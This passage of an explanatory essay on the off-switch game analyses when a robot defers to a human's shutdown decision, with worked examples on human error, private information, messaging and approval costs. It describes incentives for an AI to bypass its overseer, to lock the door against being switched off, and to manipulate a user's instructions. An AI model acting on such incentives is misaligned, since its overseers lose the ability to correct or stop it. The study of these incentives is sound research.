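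The ranking also protects H against some of the errors Carey describes. A sign error in the task utility changes what R proposes, but R still asks first, and H can refuse. A sign error in the deference utility would be much worse, because R would avoid asking whenever it could. That error seems easier to prevent than an error in a model of human wishes, since the deference utility depends only on which move R makes. In that respect it resembles the small module Carey wants.

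Real systems would probably have to learn some of these utilities from data. Nayebi shows that if the errors in the learned utilities and in R's planning are small, the probability that R acts without approval, lies or has an irreversible effect is at most proportional to those errors. Keeping them small remains difficult. Nayebi says the measures of honesty and impact work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but agents that use tools for hours would need richer data. The proofs also do not cover attackers who rewrite the utilities. Nayebi shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever misbehave, although checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

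An R that always defers also raises the question of whom it should defer to. Nayebi's ranking makes R wait for whoever holds the switch. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. It says that no one yet knows how to design a corrigible agent that still refuses to be misused.

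Deference does not guarantee a good result for H either. Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible and still do harm on average, or do good on average without being corrigible. To show that people benefit from the five utilities, Nayebi also has to assume that being off is not harmful on average and that H is vigilant. A vigilant H always presses the switch if, given what she can see, she should expect the action to be worse than being off.

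Suppose throwing the box away is worth either 6 or −10, each with probability 1/2, and H approves every proposal without looking. The original R, which knows this about H, expects −2 from waiting and 0 from switching itself off, so it switches itself off. Nayebi's R would lose more on deference by switching itself off than it would gain on the task, so it proposes throwing the box away. H agrees and loses 2 on average.

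## How well the human has to judge

Theorem 1 assumes that H never makes a mistake. To show what can happen without that assumption, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with nobody else on board. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car already has a clear objective, to drive safely to the preschool, and if something is wrong with its driving, a toddler will probably not understand the problem, let alone react sensibly. They add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on H's ability to judge.

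The car can still have an off switch, such as one that a parent holds at home. The example shows only that R's incentive to defer depends on how well the person at the switch can judge and on how sure R already is, both of which we can quantify.

### A constant rate of error

Suppose H gives the wrong answer with probability e, however good or bad the action is. As before, G is the probability that the action is good multiplied by its average benefit, and L is the same for the harm. If R waits, H lets through a share 1 − e of the benefit and, by mistake, a share e of the harm, so

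E[w(a)] = (1 − e) × G − e × L.

Subtracting the better of G − L (acting) and 0 (switching off) gives

Δ = min{L, G} − e × (L + G).

The first part is R's incentive to defer to a rational H, and the second is the loss caused by her mistakes. R gains by waiting if e is below min{L, G} / (L + G).

In the hotel example, when R's belief runs from −40 to 60, G is 18 and L is 8. The limit is 8/26, or about 31 per cent. H can get almost a third of her answers wrong and R will still ask her. When R's belief runs from −10 to 90, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5. The limit falls to 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent, which is the figure Neth gives.

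A confident R tolerates so little error because, out of a thousand bookings under the second belief, about 900 would benefit H, by 45 on average, and about 100 would harm her, by 5 on average.

| | H errs 1 per cent of the time | H errs 2 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Good bookings she refuses | 9, losing 405 | 18, losing 810 |
| Bad bookings she refuses | 99, saving 495 | 98, saving 490 |
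| Net effect of asking her | +90 | −320 |

When her error rate doubles, she still catches almost all the bad bookings, but she blocks twice as many good ones. There are nine times as many good bookings as bad ones, and each good one is worth nine times what a bad one costs.

The limit is highest, at 50 per cent, when G and L are equal and R has no reason to favour either acting or not acting. R then prefers to ask anyone who does better than a coin toss. But at any error rate above zero, R would rather act alone if it is confident enough.

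### Mistakes that depend on the stakes

A constant error rate makes H as likely to misjudge a hotel she would hate as one she would hardly mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that H is noisily rational, which means that she errs less often the more is at stake. She allows the action with probability

π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U_a / β)).

The number β, which has the same units as utility, measures how error-prone the human is. She becomes rational as β approaches zero, and her two choices approach equal probability as β grows.

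| Size of U_a | Probability that H answers wrongly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 per cent (either answer is equally good) |
| β | 27 per cent |
| 2β | 12 per cent |
| 3β | 5 per cent |
| 5β | 0.7 per cent |

This makes a large difference to the confident R in the hotel example. If β is 5, H answers wrongly in about 6 per cent of cases, five times the earlier limit, but asking her is still worth 0.18 more than booking at once. R stops asking only when β reaches about 6.6 and H is wrong in almost 8 per cent of cases. Most of her mistakes concern hotels she would neither much like nor much dislike, so they do her little harm.

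Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call noisy rationality a very simple kind of suboptimality and say that real human decisions are complex and hard to model. Noisy rationality seems to describe somebody choosing between similar hotels reasonably well. It is less convincing for emergencies, where people may make their worst mistakes when the most is at stake. A designer who assumes it there would probably overestimate how well H judges.

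### Theorem 2

Theorem 2 gives R's incentive to defer when its belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It covers any policy for H that changes smoothly with U_a, including the noisily rational one.

The derivation starts from a property of the bell curve. If p(u) is its height at u, then (u − μ) × p(u) = −σ² × p′(u), where p′ is the slope of the curve. Multiplying both sides by H's policy π(u) and integrating by parts gives

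E[π(U_a) × U_a] = μ × E[π(U_a)] + σ² × E[π′(U_a)].

The left-hand side is the value of waiting. On the right, π′ is the slope of H's policy, which is how quickly she becomes more likely to allow the action as U_a rises.

If μ is positive, R's best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting this leaves σ² × E[π′(U_a)] minus μ times the probability that H presses the switch. If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0. The value of waiting is then already the answer, and we can write it as σ² × E[π′(U_a)] minus |μ| times the probability that she allows the action. In both cases |μ| multiplies the probability that H overrules R's best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this event a correction, C, and the theorem states that

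Δ = σ² × E[π′(U_a)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Their printed proof has the two cases the wrong way round, but the theorem is correct.

The first term is the value of H's judgement. It grows with R's uncertainty and with the slope of H's policy, because a steeper policy means that her answer depends more strongly on U_a. The second term is what R would lose on average if corrections came at random. For lightning, the slope is zero, so only this loss remains. If the slope is negative on average, so that H tends to stop the better actions, R never gains by asking. For a rational H, the policy jumps from 0 to 1 at U_a = 0, and the theorem reduces to the formula for a normal belief given earlier.

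The table works through two cases in which μ and β are both 1.

| | σ = 1 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average slope of H's policy | 0.178 | 0.110 |
| σ² × average slope | 0.178 | 0.991 |
| Probability of a correction | 0.303 | 0.387 |
| Δ with this H | −0.125 | 0.604 |
| Δ with a rational H | 0.083 | 0.763 |

R acts without asking when the standard deviation is 1 but asks when it is 3, and the change comes at about 1.4. The last two rows show that H's mistakes reduce R's expected payoff by about the same amount in both cases, 0.21 and 0.16. But there is much more for her to correct when R is less sure, and this is worth 0.76 to R, compared with only 0.08 when it is surer.

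If μ is zero, the second term disappears and R prefers to ask for any positive β and σ. The toddler's car is at the other extreme, with a large β, a small σ and μ well above zero.

### Five numbers instead of a bell curve

Wängberg and colleagues argue that a normal belief and this particular kind of noise are often unnatural assumptions. They replace them with five numbers:

- the probability that the action is good
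- its average benefit if it is good
- its average harm if it is bad
- r₊, the probability that H judges correctly if it is good
- r₋, the probability that H judges correctly if it is bad

The first three give us G and L. There are then four cases, because the action is either good or bad and H is either right or wrong about it. If R waits, the action goes ahead only when it is good and she is right or when it is bad and she is wrong. Waiting is therefore worth r₊G − (1 − r₋)L. Acting is worth G − L, so its advantage over waiting is

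(G − L) − (r₊G − (1 − r₋)L) = (1 − r₊)G − r₋L.

R prefers acting to asking if the benefit H would wrongly block exceeds the harm she would rightly prevent. Suppose R has the hotel belief that runs from −40 to 60, and H catches every bad booking. R then asks her unless she refuses more than 44 per cent of the good ones. If she catches only half of the bad bookings, the limit is 22 per cent.

Wängberg and colleagues model a mistaken H as having the opposite goal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* objects that this is unrealistic, because people who make mistakes are not trying to minimise their own utility. The objection is fair as a description of people, but it doesn't affect the calculation, because with only two options a mistake always means choosing the worse one.

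More seriously, the claim that the five numbers are enough for any belief and any pattern of mistakes is wrong. The formula multiplies the probability that H is right by the average benefit, which is valid only if her mistakes are equally common among large and small benefits. A noisily rational H makes more mistakes when the benefit is small. Under the confident hotel belief with β at 5, she refuses 3.9 per cent of the good bookings and misses 28 per cent of the bad ones. The formula then values asking at 1.20 less than booking at once, but asking is actually worth 0.18 more. She would barely have enjoyed most of the good bookings she refuses, and all of them together contain only about 0.5 per cent of the total benefit. The formula is correct if r₊ and r₋ stand for the shares of benefit and harm that H judges correctly, instead of the shares of cases.

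### Orders from somebody who makes mistakes

R could also learn from H over many decisions and work out which of her answers are mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an R that receives a series of orders and can follow or ignore each one. The utility of each available action to H is a weighted sum of the action's features. H knows the weights, and R has to infer them from her orders.

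The best possible R provably obeys every order if and only if H is rational. If she is rational, each order is the best action under every set of weights that could explain her orders so far. It is therefore also the best action on average, so R obeys. If she sometimes errs, R can combine evidence from many orders and eventually recognise one that doesn't fit. Suppose she has ordered the quieter hotel room twenty times and then orders a noisy one that is no better in any other way. R can reasonably conclude that she clicked on the wrong room.

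In simulations with ten actions and ten features, R becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows H only when her order is the best action. The more error-prone H is, the more she eventually gains from an R that can disobey. But R also takes longer to become useful, because her orders are less reliable evidence of what she wants.

This assumes that R has the right model of H. The best possible R weighs her orders against its prior according to how reliable it thinks she is, so misjudging her reliability changes what it does. The same problem arises in the off-switch game. Suppose R is 90 per cent sure that the box in H's study is clutter, worth 10 to throw away, and otherwise contains papers worth 6 to keep. G is then 9 and L is 0.6, so R should ask if she errs less than 6.25 per cent of the time. She errs 5 per cent of the time, but R believes it is 10 per cent and throws the box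 away without asking. Underestimating her judgement does more harm when R's own judgement is also poor. If R's 90 per cent is right, she loses only 0.12 on average by not being asked, but if such boxes are really clutter only half the time, she loses 2.6.

Milli and colleagues find that a cruder R avoids the first of these errors. This R ignores its prior and uses the weights that make H's orders most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If it believes that she is twice as error-prone as she is, it estimates all the weights at twice their size. This leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged, so R still chooses the same action. This R also follows H's first order as long as some set of weights would make that order the best action.

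Even the cruder R can go wrong if it has the wrong list of features. In the simulations, an R that lacks some of the features H cares about disobeys too often, and can do worse than one that simply follows orders. An R with extra, irrelevant features obeys more than it needs to but eventually learns the right weights. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving R too many features rather than too few. They also propose the trial period of obedience that Carey criticised. They think R should decide for itself when to obey in the long run, but should err on the side of obedience until its models are reliable.

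### When the answer misleads

Neth's second objection to the off-switch game is that H's answer may not reflect what she wants. R might mishear a yes as a no. H might lie to R or to herself about her preferences, or say something untrue for strategic reasons. Designers could fix a bad microphone, but it is harder to prevent H from giving untrue answers.

They also can't easily make R ignore the possibility. Neth points out that a machine needs a realistic picture of human psychology for many tasks, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and often deceive each other. A machine that assumed people never send misleading signals would do badly at such tasks, so people probably wouldn't use it for anything important.

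Suppose the confident R in the hotel example thinks that 2 per cent of answers are misleading. Deferring is then worth 39.68, compared with 40 for booking at once. R would book even after a refusal, although it would then think there was an 84 per cent chance that H disliked the hotel. This is because booking loses her only 5 on average if she does dislike it, but gains her 45 if the refusal was misleading.

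This R meets all the conditions of Good's theorem, so it never objects to hearing H's answer. Listening and then choosing for itself is worth 40, the same as booking without asking. But R doesn't let her answer decide what it does. Neth concludes that wanting to learn from people differs from being willing to defer to them, and calls an R that listens and then ignores the answer "cold comfort".

Neth accepts that if R has a reasonable prior, its choice not to defer looks fine from the outside when H's answer is likely to make things worse. But designers made R uncertain about the reward because they couldn't write down the correct reward function, and a correct prior over people's wishes is presumably just as hard to write down. Whatever its prior, R has no reason to avoid asking a rational H, but if H sometimes misleads it, a strange prior can be enough to make R act without asking.

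Neth's high-stakes example comes from Russell's 2019 book. R has a plan to stop climate change that would also permanently turn the sky orange. R is confident that people would accept this and has some doubt about whether it would learn their real preferences, so it goes ahead without asking. One such case could cause irreversible damage, even if R almost always defers.

But high stakes can also make R more willing to ask. Suppose R is 99 per cent sure that the plan is worth 10 to people, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is worth −1,000. G is 9.9 and L is 10, so R prefers to ask even if people's answers are wrong almost half the time. In the orange-sky example, R acts alone only if it thinks a serious loss is extremely unlikely or underestimates how much people would mind. An R with sensible doubts about irreversible actions would ask, but those doubts have to come from its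 prior, which supports Neth's point that designers still have to get the prior right.

### Whether H has one utility function

H can make a mistake only if there is a right answer, and the off-switch game always has one because U_a is a single number. But H might care about both having a tidy study and keeping mementoes, without any fixed idea of how much of one she would give up for the other. Her preferences are then incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor finds them equally good.

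*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* looks at what happens when such a person has to choose anyway. Suppose throwing the box away is worth 6 to H for tidiness and −4 for mementoes. To reach a decision, she gives tidiness a weight w and mementoes a weight 1 − w, which makes throwing the box away worth

6w − 4(1 − w) = 10w − 4.

She agrees if w is above 0.4. The weight varies a little between decisions, depending on what is on her mind. If it follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, she agrees 84 per cent of the time and refuses the other 16 per cent.

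An R that assumes she has one utility function will conclude that throwing the box away is worth 1 to her and that her refusals are mistakes. If R is also certain of this value, Corollary 1 applies and R acts without asking. But H refuses because two reasonable concerns conflict, not because she has made a mistake. When they don't conflict, she is consistent. If throwing the box away were worth 6 for tidiness and 4 for mementoes, she would agree whatever the weight.

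Much of the data that developers use to align language models has the same weakness. People see two answers and must say which is better, usually with no option to say they can't compare them.

The paper's remedy is to let H say this and have R track several utilities instead of one. R can then rank one move above another only if it does better without trading one utility off against another. The paper proves that no other move is better in this sense than deferring to a rational H, and presents this as recovering the original result.

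However, the new result seems weaker than the original. If R throws the box away, H gets 6 for tidiness and −4 for mementoes. If R waits, both are 0, because the paper assumes that H leaves things as they are when neither option is better. Neither move is better on both measures, so R has no more reason to wait than to act. In the paper, R remains undecided in such cases and takes no action. H's protection here comes from this extra rule, which a designer would have to build in.

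### Which requests R should obey

Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to tolerate every attempt by its programmers to turn it off. This seems too broad, since nobody wants a self-driving car carrying a toddler to stop in fast traffic because the child pressed a button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) therefore specifies the circumstances in which an agent must obey shutdown requests and not prevent them.

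Thorstad is mainly interested in whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, so the circumstances that matter are those in which the agent's actions would lead to one. He also drops the usual requirement that an agent must not cause people to shut it down. If an agent's actions are about to lead to a catastrophe, it may be good for the agent to encourage people to shut it down.

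He compares a request to telling a dog to drop something unpleasant it has picked up. The dog wants to eat it, but once told to drop it, would rather obey. Similarly, an agent that normally prefers to keep running may prefer to stop when asked, because the request is evidence that something is badly wrong.

R can have reason to stop when asked even if most requests are false alarms. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to people, or −10,000 if it leads to a catastrophe, and R puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. Carrying on is then worth about 9 on average. Suppose also that people ask R to stop in 95 per cent of the cases that would end in catastrophe and in 1 per cent of all others. After a request, R's probability of a catastrophe rises to only about 0.9 per cent, but this lowers the average value of carrying on to about −84, so R stops.

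R would not stop if it thought a catastrophe was impossible, or that people ask it to stop just as often when nothing is wrong. Thorstad acknowledges that agents might be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them. He argues that anyone who thinks catastrophic shutdown failures are hard to prevent must show that agents will be like this.

Overestimating the problem also does harm, because it can lead designers to sacrifice performance unnecessarily. Thorstad discusses work by Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time. In one example, an agent collects coins in a game that lasts two steps, or five if it presses a button. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect both coins. An agent with the new training chooses between the short and the long game at random, however many more coins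 the long game offers. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a safety tax, and says that whether it is justified depends on how common and how serious resistance to shutdown is.

If the duty applies only in catastrophic cases, somebody has to decide whether a case is catastrophic. If R decides and its model is wrong, it may believe that its actions are harmless and refuse to stop. It seems better to use conditions that people can check without relying on R's judgement, such as who is making the request and whether R can stop safely.

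Another option is to make stopping safe enough that R can obey every request. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* takes this approach, giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. It notes that an aircraft's autopilot can switch off because a qualified pilot is there to take over, and that a system without such a person needs a safe state to fall back on. For the toddler's car, this could mean pulling over at the next safe place and calling a parent. A mistaken press would then do little more than delay the trip.

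## What the human and the robot each know

To know U_a, H has to know the relevant facts as well as her own wishes. For the box in her study, she must know both that she wants to keep her tax receipts and that some are in the box.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss facts that H knows and R doesn't, such as the letter from the tax office, but not facts that only R knows. Suppose R has looked in the box and seen a bundle of receipts under the newspapers, while H remembers only the newspapers. R doesn't know whether she needs the receipts, so it asks whether it may throw the box away, and she says yes. She has reasoned correctly from what she knows, but her answer is no longer a reliable guide to U_a. R could easily mention the receipts, but it would be much harder to tell H everything relevant about a thousand lines of computer code.

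### A game with two private observations

Garber and colleagues, who presented their work at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2025, call their version the partially observable off-switch game. It runs as follows:

1. Chance picks a state of the world, which neither player necessarily sees in full.
2. H and R each make a private observation, which may reveal part of the state.
3. R chooses a, w(a) or s, as before.
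4. If R chose w(a), H allows the action or presses the off switch.

Both players still receive the same payoff, and asking still doesn't reduce it. U_a now depends on the state, so H may not know its value. A rational H can therefore no longer be sure to allow every good action and block every bad one. She gives the answer that is best on average, given what she has observed and that R has asked her.

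The players know the rules and each other's policies, but not each other's observations. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies with the highest expected payoff.

### The File Deletion Game

In the main example, H wants R to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. R has either legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0, and only R knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives U_a, the payoff from running the code. The payoff from not running it is 0.

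| | R sees legacy code | R sees modern code |
|---|---|---|
| H sees version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| H sees version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer one merely fails to delete the files.

Suppose R always asks. On version 1.0, H expects (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 from allowing the code, so she presses the switch. On version 2.0, she expects (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2, so she allows it. The expected payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

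Suppose R runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. H answers as before. The legacy code yields 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. The modern code yields 5 on version 2.0 and 0 on version 1.0, where H stops it. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 7/4, and every other pair of policies has a lower one.

When R has legacy code, it bypasses H because her answer would be wrong on either version. On version 1.0 she would refuse code that works, and on version 2.0 she would allow code that fails. Asking would be worth −0.5 and acting is worth 1, so Δ is −1.5 even though H is rational. With modern code, her answer is right on both versions, and Δ is 2.5.

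H would give better answers about legacy code if she knew that R had it, but R asks the same question about legacy and modern code. If R asks only about modern code, H can infer which kind R has from whether it asks. Garber and colleagues describe this as implicit communication.

Measured by the game's payoff, H is better off when R doesn't always ask. Garber and colleagues argue that R's incentives are still worth understanding, and that the payoff may leave out some of what H cares about. For example, the optimal policies ignore any value she places on having the final say over what runs on her computer. Nayebi's ranking of deference above the task also applies to this game, and would make R ask about both kinds of code, lowering the expected payoff to 1.

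### When one player knows enough to decide

In the File Deletion Game, each player knows something useful that the other doesn't. Garber and colleagues call a player's observations redundant if they add nothing to what the other player's observations reveal about the state. Suppose H reads the version number on her screen and R has only a blurred photograph of the same screen. H can't tell what R made out in the photograph, but she already knows the version number, so R's observations are redundant.

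Garber and colleagues prove that if the robot's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot always asks. If the human's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair in which the robot never asks.

The proof is simplest when H sees everything R sees. H can then work out what the two of them would have done together under any other plan and do it herself once R asks, so R loses nothing by always asking. If R sees only a blurred copy of H's view, we can first suppose that R sees her view perfectly. Always asking is then optimal, and since that plan doesn't depend on what R sees, it works just as well when R's view is blurred. Blurring can't improve any other plan, so always asking remains optimal.

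The original game is a case of this kind. H knows U_a and R observes nothing that she doesn't know, so R's observations are redundant and R can always let her decide. The new result also holds when H doesn't know U_a, even if she is quite badly informed, as long as R knows nothing relevant that she doesn't.

This condition is still hard to meet when R is capable. The game assumes that both players draw every conclusion their observations support, which people cannot do. If H and R read the same code but only R can work out that it will crash the computer, then in practice R has information that H lacks. Garber and colleagues say that an AI system might also observe more than a person because it computes faster or has access to more sensors.

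### Why better information can mean less asking

Better information never lowers the expected payoff of two players who share a common payoff and use the information in the best way, because they can always ignore it. Garber and colleagues derive this from a theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010). Good's theorem is the equivalent result for a single decision-maker.

For this result, Garber and colleagues count information as worse only if it comes from adding noise to what each player sees, without combining their observations. Suppose someone tosses two coins, and the action is worth 2 if they land differently and −1 if they match. If H sees one coin and R sees the other, the best they can do is 3/4 on average. If H learns only whether the coins match, and R learns nothing, they get 1 on average. Anyone who saw both coins could work out whether they match, but neither player could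 do so alone in the first arrangement. The second arrangement therefore doesn't count as worse, because what H learns combines the two players' observations.

A higher payoff does not always mean that the robot asks the human more often. One variant of the File Deletion Game has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| | R sees type A | R sees type B |
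|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose H sees only the first digit of the version number. If that digit is 1, running the code is worth −3/4 on average, so she refuses. If it is 2, she allows it. R's best policy is to ask about both types, which gives an expected payoff of (3 + 3) / 6 = 1.

If H can see the whole number, she refuses on version 1.0, where type B would lose 5, and allows the code on version 1.1, where type B would gain 3. These answers are right for type B but wrong for type A. Over the three versions, asking about type A now yields a total of 0 − 2 + 3 = 1, while running it at once yields 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. R therefore runs type A without asking and asks only about type B. The expected payoff rises to (2 + 6) / 6 = 4/3, but R asks half as often as before.

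Giving R less information can have the same effect. In another example, R helps H fix bugs in her software but sometimes introduces new ones. H knows whether she is a novice or an expert, but not how many bugs there are. All six combinations in the table are equally likely.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is a novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| H is an expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

A novice allows the repair whenever R asks, and an expert refuses. The next table shows what R does in the optimal pair of policies. Garber and colleagues compare the cases in the last two rows, and the first row adds a case in which R cannot see the bugs at all.

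| What R can see | When R asks | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always | 1.50 |
| Whether there are few bugs or more | Only if there are few | 1.67 |
| Whether there are few, some or many | If there are few or some | 1.83 |

When there are many bugs, the repair is worth making for anybody, so R should make it without giving an expert the chance to refuse. If R cannot tell "some" bugs from "many", it must treat them alike, and it does better to act in both cases than to ask in both. If R can tell them apart, it can ask an expert about "some" bugs, where her refusal saves 1, and still act alone on "many". As R learns more, the payoff rises steadily, while the share of cases in which R asks falls from all to a third and then rises to two thirds.

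Garber and colleagues explain these reversals by which states the players can distinguish. New information may let the players carry out the action in a better set of states than before. Depending on the payoffs, this can require the robot to ask the human more often or less often.

### What a few messages can do

The players in the File Deletion Game could do better still by talking. If R tells H which kind of code it has, she knows everything relevant, so R can always ask and the expected payoff rises to (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. If H tells R her version instead, R never needs to ask, and the payoff is again 2. Payoff alone gives a designer no reason to prefer either arrangement, but H keeps control of the decision only in the first.

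When R can't tell H everything, letting it tell her a little more can reduce how often it asks. Garber and colleagues prove this with an abstract example, which we can read as three kinds of code and four kinds of machine. R sees the code and H sees the machine. After rescaling, all twelve combinations are equally likely and have these payoffs:

| | Code X | Code Y | Code Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
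| Machine 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Machine 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| Machine 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The 1.5 is a correction of the 1 in the published example. With a 1, R could do equally well by always asking, so the example would show only a tie.

If R can't send any messages, it does best to ask about everything. H allows the code only on machine 4, and the expected payoff is 2.5. If R can send one of two messages before it moves, it uses one for X and the other for Y, because confusing those two leads to the largest losses. Z has no message of its own. If R asked about Z with the message for Y, H would allow Z on machine 2, where it loses 1, and refuse it on machine 3, where it gains 1.5. R does slightly better by running Z without asking, and the expected payoff is about 3.29. With a third message, R can identify Z as well, so it again asks about everything, and the expected payoff rises to about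 3.46.

In this version, R stops asking in a third of cases. Garber and colleagues can make R bypass H almost all the time by making X and Y rarer and raising their stakes to match.

Letting H send messages can also make R ask more or less often. If she can tell R everything she sees, R never needs to ask. But in another of the paper's examples, when H can't send messages, R asks in only 20 per cent of cases and switches itself off in the rest because acting would be too risky. When H can send one of two messages, R sometimes learns enough to make asking or acting worthwhile, and it asks in 40 per cent of cases.

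Garber and colleagues constructed these examples to show that such reversals are possible, and they leave open how often they occur in practice. The examples show that more openness between a person and a machine doesn't always make the machine defer more, but they give a designer little reason to expect it to defer less.

### A person who doesn't read anything into the question

The optimal policies often require H to infer something from the fact that R has asked, which real people may not do. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which players who couldn't coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps ahead about each other. They also prove that computing the optimal pair of policies is hard in general, because it belongs to a class of problems with no known fast method.

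They therefore consider an H who answers as if R always asked. The examples with the three versions and with the bugs have the same results as before. In the original File Deletion Game, this H also gives the same answers, so R still runs legacy code without asking her.

But giving an H of this kind better information can lower the payoff. Suppose there are three equally likely machines, which H can tell apart, and two equally likely types of code, which R can tell apart. On machine 1, either type gains 1. On machine 2, type A gains 2 and type B loses 3. On machine 3, either type loses 4. The code loses 0.5 on average on machine 2, so H allows it only on machine 1, and the expected payoff is 2/6.

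If H can't tell machine 1 from machine 2, she allows the code on both, because it gains 0.25 on average across the two. R then asks only about type A and switches itself off if it has type B, which raises the payoff to 3/6. An H who understood that R asks only about type A would get 3/6 whether or not she could tell the machines apart. If H doesn't understand this, R has a reason to keep her from finding out which machine she has, even though it is working for her. Garber and colleagues compare this to earlier results in which an assistant interferes with what a person can observe.

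### Learning without asking

R might also disable the switch, gather information elsewhere and decide alone, a possibility that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left out of their model. R gains nothing by this if H knows U_a and is rational, because asking her about the box of papers is worth 5 and reading every page with perfect understanding would be worth no more. R gains by deciding alone only if its other source is more reliable than her answers. If she errs 10 per cent of the time, asking is worth 5 − 8 × 0.10 = 4.2. If R can read the papers and would then misjudge them only 5 per cent of the time, deciding alone is worth 5 − 8 × 0.05 = 4.6. R has no reason to ask her once it has read the papers, and if she might switch it off before it finishes, it has a reason to lock the study door first.

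If H is rational but lacks some of R's information, R can gain from gathering more information even though H makes no mistakes. In the File Deletion Game, if R can look up which version H's computer runs, it knows everything she knows and never needs to ask her, which raises the expected payoff from 7/4 to 2. MIRI's worry about fully updated deference is that R would have no reason to defer to H if it could learn everything relevant that she knows about what she wants.

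A designer could instead have R gather information to help H decide. R could read the papers and tell her about the receipts, or show her what the code does on her version. This keeps her answer useful, but it works only if she can absorb what R has found.

### Knowing what the human has seen

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, also make a result depend on who knows what, but they require R to know what H has observed. They call an agent shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever H, given her observations, should expect this to be better than letting it continue. It has to do so whether or not she gives the order. They prove that the robot in an assistance game is shutdown aligned under four conditions:

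- R can tell from its own observations what H values.
- R's decision determines whether it shuts down.
- H never requests a shutdown when continuing would be better.
- R knows everything H has observed, apart from her values, which the first condition covers.

The letter from the tax office shows why the last condition matters. Suppose H has read the letter but is distracted and doesn't press the switch. Given what she has seen, she should want R to stop. If R knows her values perfectly but doesn't know that the letter came, it will throw the box away.

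Garber and colleagues' result requires H to know everything relevant that R knows, so that R can always leave the decision to her. In Carey and Everitt's result, R must know everything H knows, and the result on redundant observations implies that such an R never needs to ask her. The two results are compatible because shutdown alignment requires only that R stop when it should, even if H's order isn't what makes it stop.

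Carey and Everitt illustrate the difference with a chatbot whose user may or may not want to continue the conversation. One chatbot manipulates the user's instructions, works out what she really wants and does the opposite of what she says. It stops when it should, so it is shutdown aligned. But if she came to care only about being obeyed, its average value to her would be −1, compared with 0 for a chatbot that shut down.

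They therefore also define a stricter standard, shutdown instructability. An agent meets it if it shuts down whenever H tells it to, ensures that she is vigilant and keeps shutdown from being harmful on average. The first two requirements together guarantee that the agent will remain at least as good for H as shutting down if her wishes change, provided the change doesn't make her less vigilant. Shutdown alignment alone does not guarantee this.

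H can be vigilant without knowing anything about R's plans if she presses the switch every time, but R is then useless to her. The more she knows about what R will do, the less often she needs to press the switch to stay safe.

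## One round, one pair of players and free approval

The more R tells H about its plans, the better she can judge them, but the more she has to read. The off-switch game omits this burden by treating approval as free. It also has only one robot and ends after a single decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left repeated decisions to future work, and later models drop each of these simplifications.

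### When asking has a price

Suppose each question lowers H's payoff by c, in the same units as U_a, because she spends time on the proposal and R waits for her answer. The loss is the same whether she says yes or no. Asking is then worth E[π(U_a) × U_a] − c, so R asks only if Δ is greater than c.

In the hotel example, if H makes no mistakes, the limit is 8 for the uncertain robot and 0.5 for the confident one. If a question costs 1, the uncertain robot still asks, but the confident one books the room without asking.

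When R's belief is normally distributed and approval is free, R asks a rational H whatever the mean of its belief. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.1 and the standard deviation is 1, R asks only when the mean is within about 0.9 of zero. With a standard deviation of 2, R asks when the mean is within about 2.5 of zero. When the mean is outside the range, R acts without asking if it is positive and switches itself off if it is negative. H therefore loses some good actions she would have approved and the chance to stop some bad ones.

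If asking lowers the payoff by c, R also loses the guarantee that asking a rational H never turns out worse than acting or switching off. Asking turns out worse by c whenever H agrees with what R would have done anyway. R has to estimate how much her disagreement would be worth, and a wrong belief can make it skip a question it should ask. Suppose R has the confident belief about the hotel, from −10 to 90, but the evidence supports the range from −40 to 60. If asking lowers the payoff by 1, R books at once, which is worth 10 on average, although asking would be worth 18 − 1 = 17.

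### Trivial questions

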